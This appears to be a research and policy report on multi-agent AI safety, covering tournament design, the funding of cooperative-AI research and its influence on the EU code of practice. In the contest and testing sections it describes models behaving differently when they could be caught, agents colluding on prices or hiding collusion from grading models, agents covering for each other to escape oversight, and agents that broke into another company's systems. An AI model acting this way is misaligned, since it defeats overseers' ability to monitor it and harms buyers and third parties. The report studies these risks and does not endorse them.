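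In July 2026, Oesterheld proposed a remedy in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Organisers would split the entrants at random into two groups, have each agent play only against the other group, and rank it only within its own. In the example, the agent and the leader would either be in the same group and never meet, or be in different groups and not compete for the same prize. Giving up a point to harm an opponent would then only hurt the agent's own ranking.

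Splitting the entrants into two groups would give less information about each agent. With 40 entrants, an agent would face 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could bring the bad incentive back by comparing scores across the groups and announcing an overall winner. Organisers could prevent that by publishing ranks without scores, but then nobody could tell whether second place was close to first. If the organisers published the entries, outsiders could run them all against each other, unless the tournament was hard to reproduce. Paying entrants by the point would be simpler in theory, but it would reward people merely for entering, and an entry fee to discourage that might bring the contest under gambling law.

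Oesterheld thinks the problem is probably small in ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without giving up much of one's own score. It should matter more in complex games and in small contests, since with two entrants, one can move up the ranking only if the other moves down.

The split removes the reason to harm opponents, but it may strengthen the reason to collude with them. In the two-seller example, a cartel raises each seller's profit from 6 to 10. This equal gain helps neither seller if they compete only with each other for first place, but if they are in separate groups, both move up in their own rankings at the buyers' expense. A contest for market agents would therefore also have to score the effect on buyers. That would fit the definition of cooperative intelligence in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024), which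 requires an agent to promote social welfare as well as its own goals.

### Telling cooperation from collusion

A test could give agents the same payoffs in two stories. In the first, two farms share a well, and each earns 10 if both pump a little and 6 if both pump a lot. In the second, two sellers each earn 10 if both price high and 6 if both price low, but customers pay for the high prices. A model that cooperates 90% of the time in both stories will usually preserve the well but also join cartels, while one that cooperates 10% of the time in both will usually protect the customers but drain the well. Developers want a model that cooperates in the first story and competes in the second, and testing agents on only one story can't identify it.

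The researchers should then test the agents both with and without a chance of being caught. Judging by its reasoning, Opus 4.8 seems to have held back partly to avoid a penalty, and that restraint could disappear in a market without an overseer. The market would also have to be realistic, because the model may recognise an artificial one. In a UK AI Security Institute test described in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (2026), it could tell real records of its use from synthetic copies 79% of the time.

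Prices are a better measure of collusion than the agents' messages, because sellers can match each other's prices without communicating. The researchers can calculate what competing sellers would charge in a simulated market and measure how far the agents' prices rise above that. They should also record how much the agents lose to scams, so that a model doesn't pass merely because it is too naive to collude.

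Anderson warns that having another model penalise any collusion it detects during training won't solve the problem while collusion still earns high rewards, since agents would have a reason to collude more subtly, or even to work together to hide it from the model that grades them. Developers will be tempted to train on good collusion tests, but they should keep at least some of them out of training, and the rewards themselves should account for the harm agents do to everyone else.

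## Who paid for the research and what the money favoured

A handful of funders pay for much of the multi-agent safety work that AI companies don't fund themselves. The largest sum has gone to work on secure systems through which agents can deal with each other, and very little has gone to the study of conflict between powerful AIs. The table shows the main commitments, but the rows can't be added together because some of the money appears twice. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation makes its grants with money from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder.

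| Funder | Recipient | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroscopic Ventures | Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million commitment | 2021 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 12 university projects | About $2.7 million, £176,000 and €172,000 | Listed to December 2024 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 5 further projects | About $365,000, £74,000 and 1 million Swedish kronor | Listed in July 2025 |
| Individuals and institutions | Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 sought | For 2026 |
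| AI companies and philanthropies | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, mostly for other subjects | Since late 2023 |
| ARIA | Scaling Trust programme | Nearly £50 million | 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with Google.org | Researchers worldwide | Up to $10 million | Call opened June 2026 |

ARIA's budget is about twenty times the value of all the grants the foundation had listed by December 2024. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a first group of teams, seven building tools and two working on theory. One of the seven embeds watermarks in robots' movements, and another supplies manufacturing data. ARIA plans to add teams every quarter. Much of this engineering would be useful to people with no interest in AI safety, so whether multi-agent safety is well funded depends largely on whether one counts Scaling Trust.

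At the other extreme, the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted $400,000 to maintain a year's reserves, pay for computing and hire a few people. It planned to hire one to three researchers for its work on personas, one to study when it is safe to intervene, and a community coordinator. None of these posts was specifically for safe Pareto improvements, the part of its work most clearly about conflict between AIs.

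The AI Safety Fund supports research on advanced models in general. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, but only two are explicitly about groups of agents. One, at the University of Toronto, is about how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents, which is also the subject of SanctSim. The other, on overseeing networks of agents, is at the Institute for Decentralized AI, part of the Cosmos Institute.

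### A foundation with one main donor

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) records a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic, including $3 million for 2024. It is unclear whether this commitment is part of the original $15 million. At that year's exchange rates, $3 million was worth almost exactly the £2.36 million the foundation received in grants, so Macroscopic evidently provided nearly all of the foundation's income.

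Lack of money doesn't seem to have limited the Cooperative AI Foundation's grants. In 2024 the foundation received more than 350 applications and funded three of them, for a total of £657,000. It asked for revised proposals for two more projects, worth about £170,000. Yet it ended the year with £2.72 million in reserve, when its policy called for about £150,000. According to the Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, the foundation's grants to institutions fell from £1.80 million in 2023 to £750,000 in 2024, although its income rose.

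The foundation apparently received few proposals that it wanted to fund, so it wrote more specific guidelines, asked only the best applicants for a full proposal, and opened a separate track for early-career researchers. The large reserve is also sensible for a charity with one main donor, since it would cover about a year and a half of spending at the 2024 rate.

Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation are also offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe, according to Astralis's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. That is as much as the whole joint call for multi-agent research. If Macroscopic decided that this other work was more urgent than multi-agent research, the Cooperative AI Foundation would have to find another donor or shrink.

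The Cooperative AI Foundation's support for students has become less generous. Eight of its first 16 PhD fellows received a full funding package. Its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but nothing for tuition or living costs. This may let the foundation support more people, but only those who already have other funding for their doctorate.

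### What the foundation's grants were for

The twelve grants on the Cooperative AI Foundation's December 2024 list fall roughly into four subjects, though some could fit more than one.

| Subject | Projects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of cooperation, including tests of language models | 4 | $1,225,000 |
| Theory of games, intentions and group decisions | 3 | $857,000 |
| How people judge whether an agent is helping or hindering | 1 | $500,000 |
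| How agents learn to cooperate | 4 | $140,000, £176,000 and €172,000 |

Most of these grants funded work to enable or measure cooperation. The project on cooperation and negotiation in language models also aimed to help people defend against deceptive or coercive models, but no grant focused mainly on threats, spite or collusion. This is a little surprising, because the foundation had always warned that cooperative skills could be misused.

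The Cooperative AI Foundation added five grants in July 2025. One paid the Center on Long-Term Risk £74,344 to study how training might give models unintended goals such as spite. Another funds work at Uppsala University to measure how capable AI systems are of coercion. A third funds a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of what interacting agents could mean for international security. The other two concern agents that adapt quickly to new teammates, and AI that helps aid workers negotiate in humanitarian crises.

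The change is easy to exaggerate, because the three grants concerned mainly with harm total about $200,000, compared with $365,000 for the other two. The foundation had made four more grants in 2025 that it had not yet published, and those could strengthen or reverse the trend.

### The $10 million call of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced a joint call for research on large groups of agents that belong to different organisations. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call. Applicants could request up to $300,000 in the lower tier or $300,000 to $1 million in the upper tier, for projects lasting one or two years. The call's budget would fund ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each.

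Schmidt Sciences, which runs the process, describes four areas of research.

| Area | Examples of what the funders want |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Simulations in which advanced agents with realistic tools and memories interact for long periods |
| Science of agent networks | Ways to predict when a group will acquire abilities or goals that its members lack |
| Agent infrastructure | Stress tests of existing systems for identity, reputation and commitment |
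| Oversight and control | Methods to detect collusion, trace failures to particular agents and intervene |

The funders emphasize testbeds most, because without them researchers can't easily compare results in the other three areas. They are also particularly interested in how agents develop new forms of communication. The GlossoGen experiment was about this, and its researchers had written about it for Schmidt Sciences.

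The funders won't pay for research on the safety of single agents, including defences against hidden instructions. They also exclude work that mainly makes agents more capable, even at cooperating, and work that trains an agent to cooperate without testing the effect on a group. They don't fund commercial products, routine uses of existing identity or reputation systems, or purely conceptual or policy work.

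The funders also exclude work on "toy systems", such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, unless the researchers have a credible way to extend their results to realistic agents. This breaks with the field's past, since much of the university work on cooperation uses such games, and the foundation itself paid for some of it. The funders still want research on conditional commitments, the idea behind CliqueBot, but they want it to work for agents that use tools and speak in ordinary language. That seems right, given how differently GPT-4o behaved in two versions of the same simple game.

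Two of the five projects that the foundation listed in July 2025 would probably not qualify either. The project on humanitarian negotiation falls under an exclusion for AI that helps people cooperate, and the Stockholm study isn't technical. The funders also left out unequal access to capable agents, which they consider a separate agenda. Hammond named it as a priority at the Toronto summer school two months later, but work on it will need another funder.

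The most debatable exclusion covers solutions that need one operator to control all the agents. A month after the call opened, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a similar incident followed at the UK AI Security Institute. In both cases, a single organisation ran the agents. A better way for OpenAI to monitor its own agents would not qualify unless it also worked for agents with different owners.

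The funders have a reason for this. Schmidt Sciences says one of their criteria is whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, and a company should want to control its own agents even without charitable funding. But a company has less reason to prevent harm to others than harm to itself, and OpenAI's agents damaged another company's security. Some problems involving a single operator's agents may therefore also need outside money.

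Only nonprofit institutions can lead a project, though companies can join as partners and independent researchers can apply through a charity. Researchers normally keep the rights to what they produce. Schmidt Sciences usually pays for one year at a time and decides on later years partly by how well the project is going. It doesn't allow applicants to use the money for lobbying.

Applications closed on 8 August, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* gave the date as 9 August. The funders expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. The foundation's *Blog*, which lists posts up to 9 September 2026, announces no awards, and no recipients seem to have become public since. It is too early to know whether the funders got the testbeds they wanted or how strictly they applied their exclusions.

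### How the sums compare with other AI safety funding

These are small amounts even by the standards of AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommended grants in one round. The joint call is worth less than a third of that, to be paid over one or two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's new research grants in 2024 were worth about a fortieth of the Fund's round.

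The comparison is rough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also supports causes other than AI safety, which makes the gap look wider than it is. But a single round leaves out what every other donor, company and government spent on AI safety that year. On any reasonable estimate of that spending, charitable funding for multi-agent safety is a small part of the total.

That doesn't settle whether the field is underfunded. Advocates of making each model safe first would expect the field to receive a small share. In 2024 the foundation turned down nearly every applicant and left most of its reserve unspent, which suggests that more money alone would not have helped much. If the joint call draws many strong proposals and the funders can support only a few, lack of money will have become the constraint.

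### The same people in several places

The people who pay for this research, carry it out and advise on it overlap heavily. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists six trustees. Two of them, Allan Dafoe and Thore Graepel, work at Google DeepMind, which helps to fund the joint call in which the foundation is a partner. Eric Horvitz works at Microsoft, and Jesse Clifton works at Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's main donor. The other two are the chair, Gillian Hadfield, an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

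Clifton's career connects three of the organisations in the table and shows how easily conflicts of interest can arise. Clifton led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025 and joined the foundation's board that June. The Center's *About us* page lists Macroscopic among its donors, along with the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation's grant to the Center, £74,344, was also above £50,000, the level at which trustees make the final decision. It is unclear whether they approved it before or after Clifton joined them, and Clifton no longer worked at the Center by June.

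Three of the foundation's seven advisers, Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, have also received grants from it. They led or co-led projects worth more than a third of the total on the December 2024 list. They may have become advisers only after receiving the grants. They are also among the best-known researchers in the field, and if the foundation refused to fund its advisers, it would lose either their research or their advice.

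The Cooperative AI Foundation has some safeguards. A committee that includes outside advisers reviews applications before the trustees decide, and the trustees are unpaid. The foundation reported no related-party transactions for 2024. That is reassuring about trustees, but such disclosures don't normally cover advisers, and the 2024 accounts predate Clifton's appointment.

The funders credit three papers with inspiring the joint call, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which are all partners in it. They also cite earlier work by many others and welcome proposals that don't match their questions exactly. Even so, an applicant who doubts that a patchwork AGI will ever appear has to persuade people who helped make the case for it. These organisations share ideas, so when several of them call multi-agent risk urgent, their agreement is weaker evidence than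 if they had reached that view separately.

Overlap also has advantages. The programmes are small, and people involved in more than one can stop them from repeating each other's work. The Institute for Decentralized AI has money from both the AI Safety Fund and ARIA, which suggests that two sets of reviewers thought its work worthwhile. Overlap is most dangerous when the same few people also decide which questions should not be funded.

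### Should a laboratory fund research on its own products?

Google sells AI agents, and through Google DeepMind and Google.org it is helping to pay for research on what could go wrong with them. The simplest argument for this is that those who create a risk should pay to study it. Academics also need advanced agents and realistic data, which the companies have. Without the companies' cooperation, researchers would probably go back to the toy games that the funders now reject.

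The joint call also keeps Google at some distance from the research. Independent institutions do the work, Schmidt Sciences runs the process, and the other partners do not sell agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation has employees of AI companies on its board, but it still published Anderson's article on the summer's incidents, which criticised how companies test and monitor groups of agents.

Critics could reply that making a company pay for research into harms it may cause is different from letting it help choose what to investigate. The company has no need to suppress an unwelcome result if nobody studies the question that would produce it. The joint call concentrates on strengthening protocols that agents already use, such as A2A, which Google introduced in 2025. The funders argue that these protocols were designed more for usefulness than for security, and that replacing widely used systems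 would be harder than improving them. Both points are reasonable, but this focus also suits Google, whose protocol is already in use, and the call does not cover research on whether some agents should be kept off the market altogether.

The funders' exclusion of power concentration raises the same concern, because a few companies, including Google, could end up controlling the most capable agents. Schmidt Sciences' charitable status may explain the ban on lobbying, but not this exclusion. The funders say power concentration is a separate agenda, which would be more convincing if one of them had announced a separate call for it.

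A fund's independence can also weaken over time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies, and an outside body, the Meridian Institute, managed it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, which the same four companies founded, took over. Nobody planned this as a way to gain control, but the companies' own association now manages money for research on their models, and the fund has lost the protection of an outside manager.

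On balance, the money from laboratories seems worth having, because many of these projects would probably have no funding without it. The more serious risk is that laboratories become the main funders and the field neglects the work they exclude. ARIA's public funding and Macroscopic's donations reduce that risk, though both organisations work closely with Google DeepMind or its employees.

When the funders announce the awards, they could address some of these concerns by publishing each funder's share, naming the reviewers, and stating who stepped aside from which decisions. Their announcements of the call didn't break down the $10 million by funder, so outsiders can't tell whether Google is a minor contributor or the main one. The funders could also promise that researchers may publish whatever they find without a funder's approval. If they committed the money for a project's full length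 at the start, a researcher whose first-year results embarrassed a funder would have less reason to worry about losing the second year's money.

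## What influence the programmes had on AI companies and governments

The clearest sign of this research in official policy is a few lines in the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI. Elsewhere, the programmes have gained readers and invitations, but it is hard to find a rule or company practice that exists because of them.

A citation shows that somebody found a paper useful. A regulator adopting a proposal is stronger evidence of influence, though the regulator might have acted anyway after an accident or at someone else's suggestion. It is rarely possible to prove that things would have gone differently without a programme.

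Citations of the programmes' work are easy to find. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Nugteren from the Canadian AI institute Mila, cites Hammond and colleagues' report and uses two of its examples, the flash crash and the pair of models that produced vulnerable code together. The 2026 Singapore Consensus discusses infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour, which closely matches one of the three functions in GovAI's scheme. But attention from other researchers isn't always independent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study of how the EU's AI Act applies to agents, received funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, which also fund GovAI.

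### Interacting agents in the EU's code of practice

Companies can voluntarily use the code to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would be relevant to only about 5 to 15 companies.

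In September 2024, before the first draft of the code came out, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024), which set out what researchers at the foundation's summer retreat wanted from regulation: sandbox tests of several interacting agents, IDs for agents, tools for tracking agents' behaviour, and ways to establish liability when several agents are involved. The foundation then joined the consultation on the code, presented a shortened draft of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and gained places in the working groups on classifying and mitigating risks. The foundation states in its annual report for 2024 that later versions of the code incorporated "a majority of our additions" on multi-agent risk.

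The annual report doesn't list those additions, but the drafts show what changed.

| Version | Date | What it lists about other AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | "Colluding" with other AI systems, apparently to seek power or resist changes to a model's goals; access to other models as tools |
| Second draft | December 2024 | "Colluding" for any purpose; "mis-coordination or conflict"; interactions with other AI systems; access to other models as tools |
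| Final version | July 2025 | The same four items, with small changes of wording |

CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December. In those five weeks, the drafters broadened one item and added two. The second draft includes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which are the foundation's three types of failure.

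### How much the code requires

These items have limited force, because a company that signs the safety chapter has to consider them when it looks for risks but doesn't have to conclude that any of them is a risk. The company first identifies the systemic risks its model might pose, then analyses each one and adds safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable. The items about other AI systems belong to the first step, where the code treats them as "potential systemic risk sources".

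The rules are stricter for four dangers, which every signatory must include: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Multi-agent failure is not on this list. The reason may be that one of the second draft's criteria for choosing risks was whether a model's provider could assess them meaningfully. Although a company can test its own model for knowledge of weapons, it can't see how thousands of customers' agents will behave towards agents built on a rival's model.

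A company could easily stop at the first step when considering price-fixing, for example, because the code counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Simple pricing software may already have colluded at German petrol stations, so the company could argue that price collusion isn't specific to advanced AI. It would find it harder to dismiss the risk that agents will cover for each other to escape human oversight, because that could contribute to loss of control, which every signatory must assess.

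The code's closest thing to a requirement for multi-agent tests is in an appendix on evaluation. Companies must test a model in conditions that match its expected use, including the tools it will have, and another part of the code counts other AI systems as tools. A developer that sells a model for use in teams of agents should therefore arguably test it in such a team. That reading would cover subagents more easily than agents run by unrelated parties, which people would not normally call tools.

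*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, a paper by the foundation's staff (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025), calls the code the first governance framework to acknowledge multi-agent risks, which may be true. Under the code, a company has to mitigate such a risk only if it first identifies the risk as systemic and then finds it unacceptable, so the paper overstates the code when it says that it clarifies providers' obligations to mitigate these risks throughout an AI system's life. The foundation got its vocabulary into the code, but not most of the measures it had asked for. The items on interacting agents don't require agent IDs, tracking of behaviour or sandbox tests.

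### Who deserves the credit

The foundation probably affected the wording. It had a place in the relevant working group and had just presented its three types of failure, and the next draft included the two that had been missing. Products and incidents don't explain the change well, because few companies were running groups of advanced agents in December 2024 and the incidents of 2026 had not yet happened.

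However, other people could have suggested the same words. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the drafters received hundreds of submissions, and the second draft's note on changes to its list of risks does not attribute the changes to anyone. Game theorists had also used these terms for decades.

Some of the drafters knew the subject well. Two vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which came out a month after the second draft. They might have raised interactions between agents even without the foundation's involvement. In that case, the field would still have influenced the code, but through a different programme. The foundation could settle part of the question by publishing the text it proposed and the date it sent it, so that others could compare it with the drafts.

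GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes Anderljung's role and adds that Alan Chan has begun to engage with a separate EU code on telling people when they are dealing with AI. GovAI researchers had already studied whether the part of the Act behind this code might require labels on what agents do. Chan's engagement could help bring agent IDs into law, but the report describes no result from it. Agent governance was one of GovAI's six main research areas in 2025, but its plans for 2026 list only four areas (risk management, threat modelling, American policy and economics), with no separate entry for agents.

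### The Brookings memo

On 2 September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a memo based on a workshop it had held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, at a conference in Paris earlier that year. The foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* (2026) summarises the memo's five areas for action. In the announcement, the foundation calls for developers, companies that use agents, evaluators and regulators to collaborate, but does not assign a task to any of them. The last column therefore shows who seems best placed to act, judging by who controls the systems or the money involved.

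| Action | What it involves | Who seems best placed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs, registries of models and ways to trace responsibility | Standards bodies to agree a format, and companies that run agents to issue the IDs |
| Evaluate | Tests and sandboxes for conflict, collusion and hostile influence between agents | Developers, together with outside testers who can obtain several companies' models |
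| Monitor | Continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the speed of the agents | Companies that run agents and platforms where agents meet |
| Report | Channels for reporting incidents before they grow into wider failures | Companies to file reports, and regulators to collect them and respond |
| Incentivise | Liability rules, insurance and standards for purchasing | Lawmakers, insurers and governments as customers |

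Most of these ideas appeared earlier in the programmes' papers. Researchers at GovAI had proposed agent IDs and incident reporting, and researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed live monitoring, circuit breakers and insurance. The foundation had wanted tests of interacting agents since at least 2024. None of the five actions covers the Center on Long-Term Risk's main proposal, which concerns how powerful AIs should bargain or respond to threats. This is unsurprising, because the Center addresses those ideas to AI companies.

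The actions also differ in how many parties have to agree. A government could start by refusing to buy agents that lack an ID or a documented way to stop them, which would require no new liability law and no agreement from other countries. Monitoring is much harder in a multi-principal system, because rivals may have to share records they would prefer to keep private.

Eight days after the announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation held a seminar on the memo with the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which had hosted the Paris conference. In its invitation, *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the foundation was still asking which actors were best placed to carry out each action. Forty experts had attended the original workshop and the question had not been settled, so deciding who should do what is evidently a difficult part of the plan.

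No government or company seems to have publicly committed to any of the five actions in response. The most promising sign is that Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, spoke at the seminar. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz expected the committee's standards to replace the code of practice by 2027. If those standards required tests of interacting agents, they would go well beyond the current code. Hallensleben's appearance shows that the foundation can get the attention of people who write standards, but not that they will adopt its proposals.

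The foundation's requests have changed little in two years. It asked for agent IDs and multi-agent sandboxes in 2024, for IDs, registries and central incident reporting in 2025, and for all of these again in 2026. The repetition suggests that governments had mostly not acted. The EU's code includes a commitment to report serious incidents, but only those involving a company's own model.

### Peace and security

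The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has presented the argument to diplomats and military officials. The foundation funds SIPRI's study of interacting agents. In an essay on the subject, SIPRI argues that highly capable agents could develop problematic behaviour when they interact, even if each is aligned on its own. It calls for limits and controls on problems within individual agents and "especially" on those that arise from interaction. It warns that interaction problems could affect international peace if states or companies deploy agents in high-stakes areas.

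This is the foundation's central claim applied to security, and military uses make it more pressing. Rival states are unlikely to let one authority test both sides' agents, so most of the remedies that work for a company running a single team of agents are unavailable. The earlier war game between AI-run nations is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show what a defence ministry would let an agent do.

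SIPRI followed the essay with a public webinar, described in its *Governing the Peace and Security Risks of AI Agent Interactions*. SIPRI also reports that in February 2026 its researcher Vincent Boulanin joined a panel at an intergovernmental summit on military AI in Spain, where he discussed whether agents pose fundamentally new challenges to peace and security. Officials have therefore heard the argument from an institute they already know, which the foundation could hardly have arranged alone. There is no evidence yet that a state has changed a policy or a negotiating position because of it. And since the foundation pays for the study, SIPRI's interest doesn't independently confirm that the danger is serious.

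### Influence that only the organisations report

Several other claims of influence come only from the organisations themselves. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's first impact report, Tilli reported a "growing openness" to cooperative AI among policymakers, but didn't name a decision that reflected it. The foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025) describes private discussions that December on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that everyone would treat as unacceptable. The foundation argued that someone must monitor groups of agents as well as individual models, because several agents could each take a harmless-looking step towards, say, a biological weapon. It also argued that incident reporting has to be coordinated, because incidents may spread through networks of agents. Its account doesn't say whether the other participants accepted these arguments.

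Australia offers somewhat better evidence. Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* claims that the institute shaped 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. That figure covers guidance on AI in general, and "shaped" could mean anything from writing a guide to commenting on a draft. But in August 2026 a government website published the institute's study of multi-agent risks and controls, by Reid and colleagues, which includes a chapter on governing multi-agent deployments. The government evidently thinks companies should read the study, but publishing it doesn't oblige them to follow it.

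### What AI companies changed

The best-documented effect on a company is Google DeepMind's participation in the joint research call of June 2026. But the company's staff wrote one of the papers that inspired the call, and Allan Dafoe, who works there, chaired the foundation until May 2025. The company may have taken ideas from the foundation, or the same people may have held those ideas at both organisations. It is hard even to define what Google DeepMind would have done without the programmes, because some of its researchers helped to create them.

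Anthropic also had a direct link to the foundation through Dario Amodei, who was a trustee until March 2025. Anthropic later ran experiments on price-fixing and on agents with conflicting instructions, which were close to the tests the foundation had recommended. However, Anthropic sells agents that work in teams, so it had its own reasons to find out how they fail. There seems to be no public record that a trustee or a paper prompted the experiments.

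Anthropic's work on inoculation prompting is the clearest case of a company using a technique from one of the programmes. However, Anthropic did some of this work at the same time as the Center on Long-Term Risk and may not have needed the Center's help. The technique also concerns the training of a single model, so its success provides little evidence about the influence of research on conflict between AIs.

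GovAI advises AI companies on their safety frameworks, the policies that state which risks would make a model too dangerous to release. In its annual report, GovAI mentions a growing number of requests for this advice but doesn't credit the advice with any change in how a company handles agents. Rajkumar now works on international policy at Anthropic, and several former GovAI fellows have joined Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They presumably use what they know in their new jobs, but nobody has traced a particular decision to any of them.

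The EU's code should in principle have had a wider effect than any of these connections. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing it in July 2025, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The signatories agreed to consider collusion, miscoordination and conflict when they look for systemic risks. But a year later, Anderson found that hardly any system cards included multi-agent tests. Signatories send their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office, so they may have done work that the public can't see. Or they may have considered these risks only briefly, which the code allows.

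### Products and incidents as the cause

Companies and officials may have begun to care about interacting agents because they started to use them, and then because the agents attacked somebody. For companies, this explains most of what has happened better than the programmes' influence does. OpenAI's researchers discussed the problem in public after their agents had broken into Hugging Face. The foundation's account of the Athens meeting also supports this explanation, since one speaker there cited the cyberattack that Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier. That attack gave officials a concrete reason to discuss agents, which a taxonomy of possible failures could not do.

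The incidents can't explain all of this, though, because the EU's wording came well before them and the funders opened their joint call a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Growing sales of agents could explain why the call came in 2026, but not why the funders focused on agents with different owners when most companies were still running their own agents in isolation. That focus closely follows the programmes' papers.

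Incidents and research may also depend on each other to have influence. An incident makes officials want to act but doesn't show them what to do. After the Hugging Face break-in, a regulator could have concluded that OpenAI needed better security, that its model was badly trained, or that groups of agents need their own tests. Within weeks, Anderson published an article arguing for group tests, drawing on a report the foundation had published 18 months earlier. The research will have a reasonable claim to have shaped the response if regulators and companies now introduce such tests and explain them by the difference between a single agent's behaviour and a group's. If they only tighten security around individual models, they will have responded to the incidents without using the research.

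Companies could make the programmes' influence much easier to judge. A developer that adds a multi-agent test to a system card could include a sentence on what prompted it, such as a paper, a customer's complaint, the EU's code or an accident of its own.
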